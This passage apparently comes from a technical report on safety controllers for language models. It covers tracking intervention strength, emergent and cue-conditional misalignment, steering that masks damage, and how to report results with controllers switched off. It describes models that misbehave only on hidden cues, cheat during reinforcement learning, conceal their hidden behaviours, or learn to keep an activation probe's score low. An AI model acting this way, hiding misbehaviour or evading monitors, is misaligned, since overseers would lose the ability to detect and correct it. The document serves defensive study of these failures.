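Operators can record the intervention strength for every request with almost no overhead. A rising average is a warning that users may be sending more harmful requests or that the base model may have become riskier. Operators can tell these apart by replaying a fixed set of prompts through each new version of the base model, as in these invented cases where nobody has changed the controller.

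| Average strength | March model, March prompts | June model, March prompts | June model, June prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly a change in traffic | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Mostly a change in the model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The live average rises from 0.10 to 0.16 in both cases. Measured on the old prompts, the new model accounts for 0.01 of that 0.06 rise in the first case and 0.05 in the second. A higher strength on old prompts could still come from a harmless shift in the activations, so the operator should check it with shadow runs on the same prompts.

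This comparison works only if the controller reads the base model's activations. A guard model that reads only the prompt gives the same text the same score however much the base model has changed, so its strength record reflects only the traffic. Even if the controller is a probe that reads activations, a steady average is weak reassurance, because a base model trained against the controller may have learned to keep the score low.

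Strengths also vary from day to day. In the ChatGPT data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. An alarm should therefore respond to lasting changes. The CUSUM test, one of three that Baldo and colleagues used, adds up small excesses over time. If the normal average is 0.10 and the operator tolerates 0.01 more, the running total is

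S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + today's average − 0.11)

If the alarm threshold is 0.05, a lasting rise to 0.13 triggers the alarm on the third day. A single day at 0.14 raises the total to 0.03, which then returns to zero within three normal days.

### Misbehaviour that survives a mitigation

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that a model can pass a test and still persistently tend to misbehave. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without saying so, could make it misbehave broadly. For example, it might praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

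Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested several ways of preventing this. All of them change the training rather than steer the model. They asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and had another model judge 100 answers to each question. Then they asked similar questions with a cue that resembled the harmful training data. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

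| Training | Model | Ordinary questions | Cue | Questions with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | Answer as a Python string | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | Answer as a Python string | 31.2 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | Answer as a Python string | 0.41 |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0 | Fishing or the sea | 1.4 to 8.7 on three selected questions |
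| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | Mention of a class | 7.1 |

Mixing in harmless data removed nearly all of the visible misbehaviour, but the model still misbehaved often when the cue was present. Training on harmless data afterwards worked much better, though a little misbehaviour remained. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can even help create a backdoor, when the poisoned examples have little effect by themselves and the clean ones are similar to them.

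Some cues are hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem requested, so that the model has less reason to adopt it generally. They trained GPT-4.1 on facts from Hitler's life with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most of these inoculated models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without the instruction did so 31% of the time. When the training instruction was restored, the inoculated models nearly always called themselves Hitler. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

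These were small fine-tuning experiments, but Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar result from a more realistic setting at Anthropic. Models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning then went through safety training on chat-like prompts. Their misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

Shadow runs on ordinary traffic could miss this kind of problem. If a cue appears in one request in 10,000 and causes misbehaviour 22% of the time, 5,000 runs would produce about 0.1 cases of misbehaviour on average. The operator therefore also needs prompts that imitate the formats, topics and instructions in the training data.

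Steering experiments provide a more direct example of masking. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data until it misbehaved broadly, then steered it towards honesty. Their two controllers act only on tokens that fall on the dishonest side of a learned boundary. One moves each such token to a fixed target, and the other pushes it across the boundary by an amount proportional to its distance from the boundary. The table gives scores on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

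| Model | Honesty without steering (%) | With a fixed target (%) | With a proportional push (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.6 and 56.3 in two measurements | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| After harmful fine-tuning | 46.2 | 79.4 | 74.6 |

Without steering, the damaged model scored 7 to 10 points lower than the original. Steering narrowed the gap to less than 2 points and made the damaged model look far more honest than the unsteered original. An operator who saw only steered scores would have had almost no sign of the damage. A broader test would have revealed it, because the damaged model gave misaligned answers to 40.7% of general questions, compared with zero for the original, and steering reduced this only to 24.2% and 20.8%.

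Steering can also suppress the broader symptoms. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that strengthening one internal feature of a misaligned Llama model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 22.92% to 1.67%. The misbehaviour should return when the operator switches the steering off.

### Interventions that change the tendency

Some interventions do seem to change the base model itself. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) compares several that act only during fine-tuning. In one of them, preventive steering, the developer adds a vector for an "evil" persona to the activations while the model trains on harmful data. Since the vector already supplies the trait, training is less likely to build it into the weights. The developer removes the vector before deploying the model.

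This largely prevented broad misalignment in supervised fine-tuning but stopped the model from learning its task in reinforcement learning. A penalty for departing from the original model also worked, but it slowed learning on tasks that required new behaviour. The best method overall mixed in harmless examples to which an aligned model assigns much higher probability than a misaligned one does. The tests of all these methods ran with no intervention active, so suppression at the time of use can't explain the good results.

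Repairing a model after it becomes misaligned can also work. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) crossed 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of corrective data and found little misalignment on a broad test after most of the repairs. But in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, and differences in the length of the training answers turned out to explain most of the effect. Dubiński and colleagues found that data mixing could hide misalignment behind a cue, and they point out that the best method in Kaczér and colleagues' comparison is a form of data mixing.

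To check whether treatment changed a model's tendency to misbehave or only hid it, a tester can switch off every intervention and give the same prompts to three models: the treated model, the misbehaving model before treatment, and a model that never saw the harmful data. The prompts should include ordinary questions and questions with cues from that data. If the treated model behaves like the third model on both kinds, the tendency has probably changed. If it matches the third model only on ordinary questions, the misbehaviour has become conditional on the cues. If it passes even the ordinary questions only with the intervention on, the intervention is masking the misbehaviour.

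The test depends on knowing which cues to try. When the training data are unknown, steering can help find them. Herbster and colleagues gave their honesty vector to an automated investigator that questioned models that had learned not to confess their hidden behaviours. The investigator uncovered 83% to 91% of the behaviours with the vector and 42% to 44% without it.

### Reporting results with the controller off

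A safety evaluation that reports results only for the protected system would give the old and new models in the first example the same score. A few more measurements would show the difference. The strengths are again invented, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Measurement | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations with the controller on | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Violations with the controller off, 5,000 runs | 0.5% (0.3 to 0.7) | 1.0% (0.7 to 1.3) |
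| Average strength on fixed prompts | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The report should state what "off" meant, since a strength floor, a safety prompt or a second filter may have stayed on. It should also give the versions of the model and controller, say how the team drew the sample and which traffic it left out, and list results for cued prompts separately. It should include results at the fallback strength, because users would get that level of protection during an outage.

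Developers can also publish a forecast before release and check it afterwards, as Williams and colleagues recommend for system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. For a service with a controller, the forecast should cover the violation rate both with the intervention on and with it off. If a team's forecasts are repeatedly accurate only when the intervention is on, the team can tell that it understands its controller better than its model.

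Outsiders can't make these measurements alone if they have no access to private traffic and can't turn the controller off. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) explores using public conversations as a substitute for private traffic. In tests by Williams and colleagues, forecasts from such conversations were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough audit, but the developer still has to provide access to the model with the controller off.

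After an incident, investigators should rerun the request with the intervention fixed at several different strengths to find out whether the controller or the intervention failed. They should publish the results along with the strength recorded in the log. They should also say whether earlier versions of the base model would have refused the request without the intervention, because a new controller threshold would not fix a decline in the base model's own refusals.

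Reports should also count serious violations that the intervention prevented, even though no user saw them. Publishing these numbers creates two problems. Attackers can use them to judge how much they would gain by defeating the controller, and a company that publishes them looks worse than one that doesn't. Developers can limit the first problem by publishing rates for broad categories and showing the prompts only to auditors. The second would largely disappear if regulators or major customers required the same figures from every developer.
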